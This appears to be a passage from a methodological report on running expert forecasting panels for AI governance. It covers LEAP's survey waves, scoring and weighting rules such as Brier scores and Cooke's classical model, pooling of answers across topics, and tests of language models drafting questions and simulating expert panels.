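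That practice will probably make the members better forecasters than the experts they represent. This helps if the programme wants good estimates, but it is a problem if the programme wants to know what AI policy specialists in general think, because the panel will slowly become less typical of them. Members may also remember their last answer and repeat it to look consistent, which would hide a change of mind.

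For a programme that runs for several years, a rotating panel seems the best compromise, because it lets the coordinator watch for these effects. If newcomers give audits 60 and fourth-time members give them 68 in the same wave, the difference is related to staying on the panel, perhaps because practice changes members' answers or because sceptics quit. The background log from recruitment may help to tell which. But with four waves per expert, no member is left from a year earlier, and the margin on a one-year change goes back up to 3.6 points. If yearly change is the main interest, each expert should stay for two or three years.

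A standing or slowly rotating panel also builds a record of each member's accuracy. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect predictions of study results, ranks forecasters by average error only once they have made at least ten numerical forecasts with known results, across at least five studies. Few people would reach that threshold if each round drew a new sample.

### LEAP's first ten waves

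LEAP is a standing panel that its organisers intend to survey every month for at least three years. It completed ten waves between June 2025 and early July 2026, most of them with a theme.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June–August 2025 | General AI progress |
| 2 | 18 August–15 September 2025 | AI in science |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Adoption and social impact |
| 4 | 20 November–20 December 2025 | AI research and development |
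| 5–7 | Early 2026 | Security and geopolitics, economic effects, robotics |
| 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Long-term timelines |
| 9 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Major risks |
| 10 | 16 June–7 July 2026 | Benefits |

Giving each wave a theme lets experts concentrate on one subject, but it also means they forecast each subject only once. They forecast risks in Wave 9 and benefits in Wave 10 only a few weeks apart, so comparing those forecasts is fairly safe. In Wave 10, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 1.1 million fewer people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Comparing that forecast with the ones on AI research would be riskier, because experts made those half a year earlier.

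The organisers planned to start repeating questions in the second year and began slightly early, in Wave 8. The repeated question used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Members estimated the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level implied by these answers.

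| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which fits Todd's finding that the superforecasters had underestimated progress more. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

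Individual answers moved much more than the averages. While 74% of members stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Only a panel can show this, because two fresh samples would have shown just the small net rise. Some of the members whose answers moved may have given a loosely considered answer both times rather than changed their minds. A programme could check this by asking a few dozen members the same question again after two weeks, when little has happened. If a quarter of them also move by more than one level, most of the individual movement over nine months is probably noise.

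264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Since 399 took part in at least one of the first three waves, at least 66% of those who answered the first time did so again nine months later, which is good for a demanding survey. The largest loss came at the start, when completed expert surveys fell by 23% after Wave 1, compared with 4% after Wave 2. A programme could run a short trial wave before fixing its membership, so that people who would drop out immediately do so before the series begins.

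Dropout also varied by profession. Between the second and third waves, LEAP lost 7.2% of its policy specialists and 1.7% of its economists. Those losses were only about seven people and one person, so the difference could easily be chance. But if the same rates held for ten waves, 47% of the policy specialists and 84% of the economists would remain. As with a Delphi, the coordinator should report change only among people who answered both times, though this won't show the views of those who left.

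Monthly waves still leave gaps, so the coordinator may want to run a short extra survey after a major event. Automated forecasts could help decide when to run one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several language models update their estimates of catastrophic risks in near real time. A sudden jump in these estimates would be a reason to survey the experts again.

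### Two panels from the social sciences

The US Economic Experts Panel, run by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, sends prominent economists only one or two statements about policy at a time. They say how far they agree, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The centre publishes both unweighted results and results weighted by confidence. If three economists agree with a confidence of 4 each and two disagree with a confidence of 9 each, 60% agree in the unweighted results and 40% in the weighted ones.

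The short format has kept busy people answering for more than a decade, but the statements usually concern issues already in the news. Choosing questions this way would be a mistake for a programme that compares topics. It would ask about audits just after an audit had failed and about export controls just after a smuggling case, so it would score each topic at an unusual moment.

A 2016 paper argued that many of the polls' statements invited textbook answers, and found that responses clustered by political leaning and by university department. Panellists often complain in their comments about vague phrases such as "greatly increase". The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the polls had lowered his opinion of the profession's consensus on subjects outside the respondents' own research. A standing panel is likely to have this problem, because the same people answer questions on every topic.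 The political clustering does less harm to a series than to a single result, because if the panel leans the same way every year, the lean largely cancels out when readers compare one year with the next.

To keep people on its panel, the Social Science Prediction Platform pays members $200 for each half-year in which they complete at least 80% of the 15 to 25 projects usually posted, according to its *About the Forecasting Panel*. Those in the top half for accuracy get another $300 after a year. A member who completes the minimum 16 out of 20 projects gets $12.50 per project from the $200 payment. By comparison, LEAP pays $167 per survey, but its surveys are probably much longer and its experts more senior, since graduate students can join the platform's panel.

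LEAP pays for each survey completed, while the platform's payment depends on completing 80% of projects. That gives members who have finished 15 of 20 projects a strong reason to do one more, but those who have finished only six with a month to go have a reason to give up. The platform warns members who are falling behind, which should help some of them reach 80%. The rule also lets members skip a fifth of the projects, and they will probably skip the ones they find hardest. A governance programme that adopted the rule should say which topics members may skip, or its most technical topics will get the fewest answers.

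### The proposal for a yearly consensus at NeurIPS

A conference could also bring experts back at regular intervals. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS should take on this job. NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani separates producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus on it. The International Scientific Report on AI, written by 96 experts, summarises the evidence, but Bommasani knew of no established process for forming a consensus.

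The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly and reach agreement by argument instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and they record dissent. Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that the aim is to find out what they do agree on. The industry's influence at NeurIPS is a more serious worry, but Bommasani thinks the conference can manage it as it already manages conflicts of interest in peer review.

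A negotiated text would be useful to legislators, but comparing successive versions is a poor way to track expert opinion. If one report calls audits "likely" to prevent accidents and the next calls them "very likely" to, the change could come from new evidence, new authors or negotiation over the wording. The climate panel has also produced only six reports in 37 years, which is too slow for questions about AI. Many people at NeurIPS know a lot about models but little about how regulators work.

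The conference would be more useful to a programme as a fixed date for repeating questions. Every year, organisers could give a random sample of attendees the same ten linking items, to be answered privately before any discussion, and let working groups draft a consensus afterwards. The private answers would form an annual series, and recruitment would cost little because the experts would already be there.

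### Changing a question without losing the series

A question's meaning can change even if nobody edits it. For example, "the most capable models" refers to different models now than it did in 2023. LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence handles this well by comparing AI with what professionals could do in 2025, so the standard stays fixed even if people improve with AI's help.

A fixed deadline causes a less obvious shift. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that Congress will pass an audit law within five years, and thinks it equally likely in any year. If a year passes without a law, her answer for the same deadline should fall to 43%, because only four years are left. A reader might think she had become more pessimistic when she hadn't changed her mind. Asking about both a fixed date and a fixed period, such as the next five years, avoids this confusion.

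If a new question turns out to be bad, it is best to drop it. Murphy and colleagues left out a question on AI use during school lessons because so many people had misread it. If only the description of the results is wrong, as with LEAP's vote shares, the organisers can keep the question and just correct the text, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

When replacing a bad question that has several years of answers, the coordinator needs to measure how much the new wording changes the results. In the same wave, the coordinator randomly gives half of the panel the old wording and the other half the new one. If the old wording averages 70 and the new one 62, the wording accounts for the eight-point difference, and the coordinator can subtract eight points from the earlier results to make one continuous series.

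With 240 experts and a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error on those eight points is about five. If each half of the panel gets the other version in the next wave, everyone will have answered both, and the margin falls to about two, assuming each person's answers correlate at 0.7. Any general change between the two waves cancels out, because half of the panel went from the old version to the new and the other half from the new to the old.

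The correction assumes that the wording made the same difference in earlier years, which nobody can check. It can also produce impossible scores near the ends of the scale. Subtracting eight points from a score of 5, for example, gives a negative number. It is safer to publish both series, mark the overlap, and present the joined line as an estimate. Changes to the answer options also need a bridge. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its estimate of what AI access is worth to users isn't directly comparable with older figures for search engines and email, partly because its survey offered larger amounts of money.

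### When to retire a topic

Events settle some topics. Congress may pass the law, or companies may adopt a practice so widely that the only question left is how well it works. In other cases the measure changes. The programming benchmark from Wave 4 replaces its problems regularly, so a drop from 33% on one set to 25% on the next wouldn't show that AI had become worse. A topic can also stop being informative. If support for audits stays between 96% and 98% for three waves, the experts' time would be better spent on another topic, or on a harder question about audits, such as how long a delay they would accept.

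The programme should write down its rules for retiring topics before the first wave. For example, it could retire a topic after three waves in which its average moves by less than two points and at least 90% of experts agree. Without such rules, the coordinator may retire topics because they are dull or because a funder dislikes the results. Retired topics are also worth bringing back every two or three years, since an accident can unsettle expert opinion.

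Retiring topics changes the programme's averages. Suppose 20 measures have an average support of 60%, and the coordinator retires four with 90% support. The average for the remaining 16 is 52.5%, although nobody has changed an answer. Comparisons over time should use only the topics present at both dates, and the coordinator should draw each replacement at random from the same part of the original list. Forecasts on a retired topic remain open until their dates arrive, so someone has to keep checking the outcomes.

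## Scoring, weighting and pooling the answers

The coordinator has to decide how to combine the answers and whether to give some experts more weight. Both decisions depend on whether anyone will learn the right answer. If experts give a probability that Congress will pass an audit law by the end of 2029, the coordinator can score their forecasts in 2030. Estimates of the law's effect are much harder to score, and opinions on whether Congress should pass it can't be scored.

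### Scoring a forecast

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. In LEAP's second wave, experts gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. For 2030, Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 20%, with a quarter of the experts at 10% or less and a quarter at 50% or more.

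| Forecast for 2030 | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that experts get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. Lower scores are better. An expert who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, and says so, has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 10% instead, her expected score is 0.17, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25. Large prizes for the top few forecasters can undermine this incentive, because extreme forecasts give a better chance of finishing first.

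For quantities, LEAP asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and penalises errors unevenly. Suppose an expert's 25th percentile for next year's serious AI incidents is 80, meaning she sees a 25% chance of fewer than 80. Her penalty is three times as large if the result is 70 as if it is 90. She therefore minimises her expected penalty by reporting her true 25th percentile.

### Deciding whether the event has happened

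AI solved two of the prize problems in the autumn of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Scoring LEAP's forecasts is still not straightforward. The question resolves on "credible reports" by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a five-mathematician panel must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. The Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes that problem as having "apparently been settled". In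 its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Institute welcomes the Riemann proof but expects that people will need long, hard work to understand it.

Neither statement is a prize award. For a prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a solution be published in a suitable refereed outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept the solution. The forecasts' scores therefore depend on how one reads the question.

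| Reading | Earliest possible "yes" | 2027 question | 2030 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute reports that someone has found a solution | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| The institute accepts the solution under its prize rules | Autumn 2028 | No | Still open |

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, explains his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He used the second reading, noticed the two-year rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. His Brier score will be almost zero on that reading but 0.96, close to the worst possible, on the first. For 2030 he said 40%, and he suspected that the prize rules might have lowered other people's forecasts. The institute that awards the prize took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. At the same pace, a proof published in 2026 would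 count in 2033, too late for the 2030 question.

The scores will partly measure how people interpreted the prize rules. A programme can avoid this by asking separately about the event and its official recognition, such as whether Congress will pass an audit law and whether an agency will enforce it. If a question turns out to be ambiguous after it has been sent out, the organisers can publish the scores under both readings.

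### Why one event says little about skill

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster, even when nobody disputes it. Suppose every event on a list has a 20% chance of happening. One expert always says 20%, and another always says 40%. The second expert's forecasts are worse, but they score better whenever the event happens, which is one time in five. Over ten independent questions, the first expert finishes ahead 68% of the time, ties 20% and finishes behind 12%. Over 50 questions, the first expert finishes ahead 94% of the time.

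A programme therefore needs dozens of questions that resolve within a year or two, on subjects that don't all depend on the same thing. LEAP's three deadlines for the prize problems are closely linked, because a solution that met the first would also meet the other two.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how much the choice of subject matters. Its 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known outcomes.

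| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | Gave it 9.3% | Gave it 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Gave it 7.2% | Gave it 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | Gave it 20.1% | Gave it 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Gave it 2.3% | Gave it 8.6% |
| Hydrogen from renewable electricity costs $7.50 per kg in 2024 | Expected $4.50 | Expected $3.50 |
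| Machines capture 0.01 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024 | Expected 0.32 million | Expected 0.60 million |

In every row, the domain experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. An organiser who had scored only the AI questions would have given the domain experts much more weight, and one who had scored only these climate questions would have given the superforecasters much more.

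Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A programme should publish the scores of such rules next to its experts' scores so that readers can tell whether the experts improved on them.

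In the tournament, participants' short-term forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Weighting participants by that accuracy would therefore have changed the estimates of those risks very little.

### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Most governance programmes can't wait years to learn who forecasts well. They can instead use Roger Cooke's classical model, which the WHO used to study foodborne disease. It weights each expert by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers can check. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure in detail.

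The organisers first write the seed questions. The best ones ask for predictions in the same field that will resolve soon after the session. For audits, a seed question could ask how many flaws a forthcoming report on a tested model will list. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane advise at least 15, all in the same format as the questions of interest, for a session that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 other questions.

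For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organisers then count how many of the true answers fell into each interval. If M is the number of seed questions, s the share of true answers in an interval and p the probability she assigned to it, they calculate

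gap = 2 × M × (sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p))

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get a gap at least this large by chance. With ten seed questions, for example:

| True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The third expert is clearly overconfident, because six of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that she was 90% sure of. The gap between the first two experts' scores means little. In Hanea and Nane's example, those two experts gave identical ranges, and the second scored lower even though four of that expert's medians were exactly right. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good. In the studies before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored below that level.

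An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a flat distribution over the range of plausible answers. Suppose two experts estimate the percentage of flaws that a test finds. For the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, one gives 40, 50 and 60, and the other gives 10, 50 and 90. On a range from 0 to 100, their information scores are 1.15 and 0.04.

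An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, and it is zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. The organisers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. For example:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 52% |
| B | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.390 | 48% |
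| C | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

Finally, the organisers average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging the percentiles is easier but can give a badly overconfident result. If one expert is nearly sure that a test finds 10–20% of flaws and another that it finds 70–80%, averaging their percentiles gives 40–50%, which both of them consider almost impossible. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' ranges as likely outcomes.

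### What the database of past studies shows

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects including ice sheets, tobacco and obesity. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions.

Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the result. Reusing the questions favours performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times.

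The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. On questions that were not used to set the weights, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights but somewhat less well calibrated. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, and it shrinks as the number of seed questions grows. But a legislator worried about an unlikely disaster may prefer the wider, better-calibrated range that equal weights give. In one of the 33 studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many seed questions were used to set them.

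Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the advantage of performance weights would hold on new questions. He tested 14 earlier studies by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Performance weights did better in nine of them, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

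Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it always gives extra weight to whoever was wrong about the removed question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, so together they predict 50%. If we remove one tails result, the first expert's record looks better and her weight rises to four times the other's. Together they now give tails only a 32% chance, so they predict the removed result worse than they did with equal weights.

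This is a good objection to the critics' test, but it doesn't prove that performance weights are better. Removing 20% of the questions introduces a milder version of the same bias, so the true advantage of performance weights may be larger than Colson and Cooke found. But Cooke invented the method, and their test measures success with the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do well if the aim is just a good central estimate.

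Equal weights are a sensible default for a governance programme. Performance weights require seed questions, and 15 of them at five minutes each would take an expert 75 minutes. Good seed questions are also hard to find when the topic is a law's effects. Using performance weights also means assuming that experts who do well on seed questions do well on the questions of interest. The programme could try performance weights on two or three technical topics and publish the results under both weightings.

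The database is also the best precedent for pooling studies that follow one protocol. No single panel had enough seed questions to compare the two methods reliably, but 33 panels together did. They could be combined because each study kept the same kind of record and the scores didn't depend on the units. Colson and Cooke pooled data on how well a method performed, so their result can't be used to draw conclusions about the panels' subjects, such as ice sheets or tobacco. They left out the WHO study because its 134 panels shared many of the same 72 experts, and their analysis treats panels as independent. AI governance panels also share members, so anyone pooling them would have to allow for the overlap.

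### Questions that never resolve

If no outcome will ever be available, the organisers can score experts on how well they predict each other's answers. Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock have recommended a version called reciprocal scoring for questions about catastrophic risk. The organisers could randomly split 40 experts into two groups and ask each expert to predict the other group's median answer, with higher rewards for closer predictions. If an expert expects the other group to think carefully and reach roughly the right answer, her best strategy is to work out the right answer herself. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work by Karger and others in which similar combined forecasts proved accurate.

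The method can reward conformity. Suppose an expert has seen confidential test results and believes that 95 of every 100 serious incidents would still happen under an audit law. She also knows that most of her colleagues expect about 70. If the other group's median turns out to be 72, an answer of 95 misses by 23 and an answer of 70 misses by only 2. The rule therefore rewards her for leaving out what she knows when it would be most useful to the programme.

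To reduce this problem, the coordinator can ask each expert first for her own estimate and then for her prediction of the others' median. Only the prediction can earn a prize, and the programme publishes the estimate as her view. A large gap between the two also shows that she knowingly disagrees with her colleagues, which makes her reasons worth reading. Her own estimate earns no reward for accuracy, but the programme can pay for good reasons instead. LEAP offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful and informative explanations on its question about AI's impact by 2040, which it did not plan to resolve.

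### Why accuracy should not weight opinions about what ought to happen

An expert who predicts incidents well has no special authority on questions of value. If engineers did better than lawyers on the seed questions and the programme used weights based on their scores to pool answers to "Should Congress pass an audit law?", the result would lean towards engineers' values while appearing to reflect knowledge.

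Raking is still legitimate here because it helps estimate what a defined population thinks, but the programme should also show the full distribution of answers for each group. Two measures could both have 50% support, one because every profession is evenly split and the other because 90% of academics and 10% of lab staff favour it. A legislator would want to know about this difference because the second measure is likely to face organised opposition.

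### Combining the experts on one topic

The median is a good default for a single number, because a few extreme answers barely move it. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is 13.4%. The mean is better if the fifth expert may know something the others don't, so publishing both is useful when they differ this much.

Medians cause trouble when answers have to add up. Suppose three experts assign these probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress:

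| Expert | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medians add up to only 60%. Murphy and colleagues therefore use means for questions of this kind and medians for most others.

A single number also hides how uncertain the panel is. To measure the total uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three percentiles, combined the curves into one distribution and split its variance into two parts:

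total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

If one expert expects 20 and another expects 40, each with a standard deviation of 10, the variance within experts and the variance between their means are both 100. Half of the total variation then comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. The split in LEAP's forecasts was almost the same, with 49% within experts and 51% between them. Reporting only the spread of the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the variation.

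The share of variation in forecasts that comes from each expert's own uncertainty, rather than from disagreement between experts, differs by question. It was 53% for AI-assisted work in 2030 but 41% for sales of AI-discovered drugs that year. A high share suggests that everyone lacks evidence, so more research may help. When disagreement accounts for more of the variation, finding out why experts disagree may be more useful. These shares are approximate because LEAP asked only for the middle half of each expert's range and extrapolated the rest.

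### Pooling across topics

Topics with few experts tend to end up at the top or bottom of a list by chance. A hierarchical model corrects for this through partial pooling, which moves each topic's score towards the average of all topics. The fewer experts a topic has, the further its score moves. If T is the standard deviation of true scores between topics, S the standard deviation between experts and n the number of experts on a topic, then

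weight on the topic's own score = T² ÷ (T² + S²/n)

The rest of the weight goes to the overall average. In this example, the average is 60 out of 100, T is 10 and S is 20.

| Topic | Experts | Own score | Weight on own score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 40 | 75 | 0.91 | 73.6 |
| Export controls | 5 | 80 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| Incident reporting | 40 | 50 | 0.91 | 50.9 |

Export controls had the highest score, but it came from only five people. After partial pooling, audits come first. The difference is still too small to support firm conclusions about the order.

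Partial pooling assumes that the topics are similar enough for the scores on one to help estimate another. If experts rate binding measures much lower than voluntary ones, the model should move each measure towards the average for its own kind. Pooling also can't correct bias. If the five people who chose to rate export controls all campaign for them, the score for export controls is too high, and the model doesn't account for the campaigning. A ministry interested in one measure will also want its unpooled score.

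Reports of an average effect across topics should include the standard deviation of the effect between topics, as Clifford and Rainey suggest. Suppose a briefing raises support by 5 points on average, with a 95% interval of 3 to 7, and its effect has a standard deviation of 5 points between topics. The interval describes only the average. The effect on a new topic from the same list would probably lie between −5 and 15 points, so the briefing might lower support there.

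### What to publish so that others can add topics

Clemen and later critics could test Cooke's method because the data from the studies were available to them. Another team can add a topic to a governance programme, or pool its own results with the programme's, if it has the following:

| Material | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact questions, briefings and answer scales, with every version | To ask the same thing about a new topic |
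| The topic list, the rule behind it and the random draw | To see which topics the results cover |
| Each expert's answers from every round, under a code that stays the same across topics | To separate generous experts from popular measures, and to measure changes of mind |
| Date of each answer | To allow for events between topics |
| Profession, type of employer and declared interests, in broad categories | To report groups separately and check the balance of the panel |
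| Topic assignments, discussion groups and facilitators | To allow for answers that are not independent |
| Seed questions and their answers | To recalculate accuracy weights |
| Rulings on how forecasts resolved | To score new forecasts by the same standard |
| Weights and analysis code | To reproduce the results |

Small differences in software can change the findings. Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard program for the classical model. They also mention errors, since corrected, in the code they used for their own analysis, which came from another team.

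Anonymity limits what a programme can release. If a panel has only nine people from frontier labs, readers may be able to identify one of them by profession, country and a distinctive set of topics. The organisers can merge small categories, withhold written reasons that reveal an employer, and give the full file only to researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement. They should tell experts about these arrangements before the first session, because people who have already answered under a promise of secrecy may refuse to let the programme share their answers.

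## Using language models to cover more topics

A programme with 100 topics and 40 experts on each would need 4,000 sessions. At an hour and three-quarters per session, that is 7,000 hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at LEAP's rate. The field doesn't have enough specialists to supply those hours. Language models could take over part of the work, and the risk depends on how much of the experts' judgement they replace.

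| Use | What the model does | What can go wrong | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Fills in the question template and writes the briefing | A slanted briefing reaches every expert | A specialist edits each draft |
| Summarising | Condenses the experts' reasons between rounds | A minority argument disappears | Experts also get the full comments |
| Interviewing | Asks each expert follow-up questions | Leading questions move the answer | A random half of the experts skip the interview |
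| Standing in for experts | Gives the estimate itself | The estimate is wrong and nobody notices | Human panels answer some of the same questions |

### Drafting, summarising and interviewing

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collect and summarise published evidence for two panels of six senior experts on exercise training. A human facilitator chose the sources the model could use and checked its material before the experts saw it. A governance programme could prepare its briefings the same way.

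Models can also write questions. Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, had GPT-4o mini write new questions after each round of answers. They expected many near-duplicates and used software to remove them. For a programme that compares topics, having the model fill in the fixed template is safer.

Summarising with a language model is attractive because experts write more than analysts can read. The repliCATS analysts, for example, left 32,507 of the participants' written reasons unclassified. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a model classify 1,862 such reasons for $11.81. At that price, classifying the remaining repliCATS reasons would cost about $206, though someone would still have to check a sample by hand.

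An interview conducted by a language model could catch misreadings that a form would miss. When an answer looks implausible, the model can check whether the expert meant it, using the same words for every expert. But a question such as "Have you considered the cost to small firms?" would push answers in one direction. The coordinator can interview only a random half of the experts on each topic to see how much the interviews change the answers, then read the transcripts to find out why.

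### Simulated experts and known answers

Replacing the experts with a language model saves the most time but needs the most evidence to justify it. In Scalable Delphi, one language model simulates a panel of five experts. Each expert has a persona, a short description of a professional background such as malware analysis or threat intelligence. The panel follows the usual Delphi steps, and the same model writes the feedback between rounds.

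Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers about how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. For example, they hid one agent's success rate on the Cybench exercises, showed the panel the other 19 rates with a description of each agent, and asked for the missing number. The panels answered in a single round, so the results don't show whether feedback helps.

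| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI agents had to do | Find, exploit and fix flaws in real software | Solve hacking exercises | Write exploits for known flaws |
| Correlation with the true rates (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | 5.7 / 6.1 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 5.6 / 4.9 |
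| Average error from guessing the mean of the other agents | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Correlation within one type of task, with all information | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| The same, with the agents' and benchmark's identities withheld | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

These are good results, and memory doesn't seem to explain them. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without seeing any other scores, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. Two of the three open-weight models they tried did about as well as these two.

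The last row shows that the accuracy came from the names and descriptions. Without them, the panels could do little more than guess from the pattern of the other scores. Guessing near the average of those scores even produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. With names, one persona estimated GPT-4o's score at about 30% because it expected the model to do worse than Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (38%) but better than o3-mini (22.5%). A simulated panel can therefore place an unfamiliar case among familiar ones with known results.

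The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals.

### Simulated and human panels on the same questions

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated experts with human experts on a single scenario, in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part. These nine and five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how AI at five levels of capability would change quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that each step of an attack succeeds.

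The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the risk model combines the estimates, so the human experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

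The personas also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. On some questions, the personas expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task. This was illogical, because they had been told that the more capable AI could also solve the easier tasks. The human experts made mistakes too. One ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower.

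In early trials, a second round with feedback didn't noticeably improve the simulated estimates, so Murray and colleagues ran only one round. They then relied on simulated experts for eight other attack scenarios that no human panel had estimated. A cybersecurity expert reviewed all the values for plausibility, which would catch absurd answers but probably not a consistent bias.

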